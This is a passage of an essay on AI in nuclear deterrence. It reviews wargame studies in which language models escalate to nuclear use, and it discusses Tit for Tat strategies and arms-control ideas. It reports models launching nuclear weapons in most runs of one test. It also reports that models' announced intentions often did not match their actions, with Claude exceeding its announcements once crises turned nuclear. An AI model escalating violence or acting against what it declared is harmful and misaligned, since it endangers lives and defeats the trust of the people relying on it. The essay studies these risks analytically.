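| Touchent | One move, no retaliation, prompt in English | 100 per cent of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in an escalation scenario | Under 2 per cent of answers |

The figures measure slightly different things, since a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game and only one in a single question. But a model that almost always launches in one test and almost never in another has no single "rate of nuclear use" that could be applied to a real crisis.

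Small changes in instructions can also affect a model's decision. Given the same English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. In the escalation scenarios used by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and a non-nuclear option on others. Such a machine would be as hard for its owner to predict as for a rival.

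Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, made the main objection to drawing conclusions about war from games like Payne's. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between models produces information only about models. They also argue that models escalate because public writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war early. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence requires it. They voice their doubts in private, where no model can learn from them.

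According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, who has run such games with both people and models, told Politico: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation." She and her team also suspect that the training data causes this. But escalation is not inevitable. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining.

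A purpose-built deterrent would differ from all the players in these experiments. It would take sensor data as input rather than a story about an ambitious leader, and it might have only two possible outputs, launch and wait. Perimeter could not have escalated to gain territory, because none of its rules concerned territory. A deterrent's designers would also choose its launch conditions directly, whereas a chatbot's behaviour in a nuclear crisis is mostly a by-product of training for other purposes. The experiments are therefore more relevant to language models that advise leaders, and apply to the deterrent itself only if its builders relied on a similar model to interpret the rival's behaviour.

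### Machines built to wait

The two computers in *Colossus* avoid fighting each other by joining forces against their owners. A more attractive hope is that machines would keep the peace for their owners. Machines don't panic or worry about looking weak, and designers could make them state their intentions plainly and wait longer before acting than a frightened person would.

There is some evidence that simple programs can do this. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a repeated game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated at first and then copied its opponent's last move. But if one of two Tit for Tat programs betrayed the other by mistake, they would go on punishing each other in turn, as in a chain of alerts with r equal to 1. Later researchers found that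 a more generous version, which overlooked some betrayals, did better when mistakes were possible. If each program overlooks a third of betrayals, r falls to two-thirds and the average chain has three moves, including the original mistake.

Axelrod's programs played hundreds of rounds for small stakes, so they could learn from experience which opponents would cooperate. A nuclear deterrent can't learn that way, but if its weapons can survive a first strike, it can ignore an alert, wait for explosions, and still retaliate. If they can't survive, its designers will be tempted to make it respond quickly, before an attack is confirmed.

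Restraint in smaller disputes is harder to program safely. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost every game against another model because its opponents learned that it would yield to pressure. It abandoned restraint when a deadline made defeat certain. A designer could program a stricter limit than the one GPT-5.2 acquired in training, but a rival that knew the limit could exploit that too.

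The experiments give little support to the hope that automated systems would signal their intentions clearly. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on about three-quarters of turns, and Gemini did so on half. Claude's actions mostly matched its announcements when little was at stake, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. Designers could forbid a system to bluff, but the rival would still have to trust that they had done so.

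Vaddi suggested to ChinaTalk that AI might give a president a few more minutes by detecting an attack sooner, but those minutes are lost if the rival uses similar technology to attack faster. Both sides gain only if at least one uses the extra time to wait.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make governments more careful about where they use it. He thinks there is too little evidence to tell, because armed forces have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. One of his suggestions is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, naval officers from the two countries met regularly to review dangerous encounters between their ships. Autonomous weapons would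 record such encounters better than a ship's crew, but each side would have to show its records to the other.
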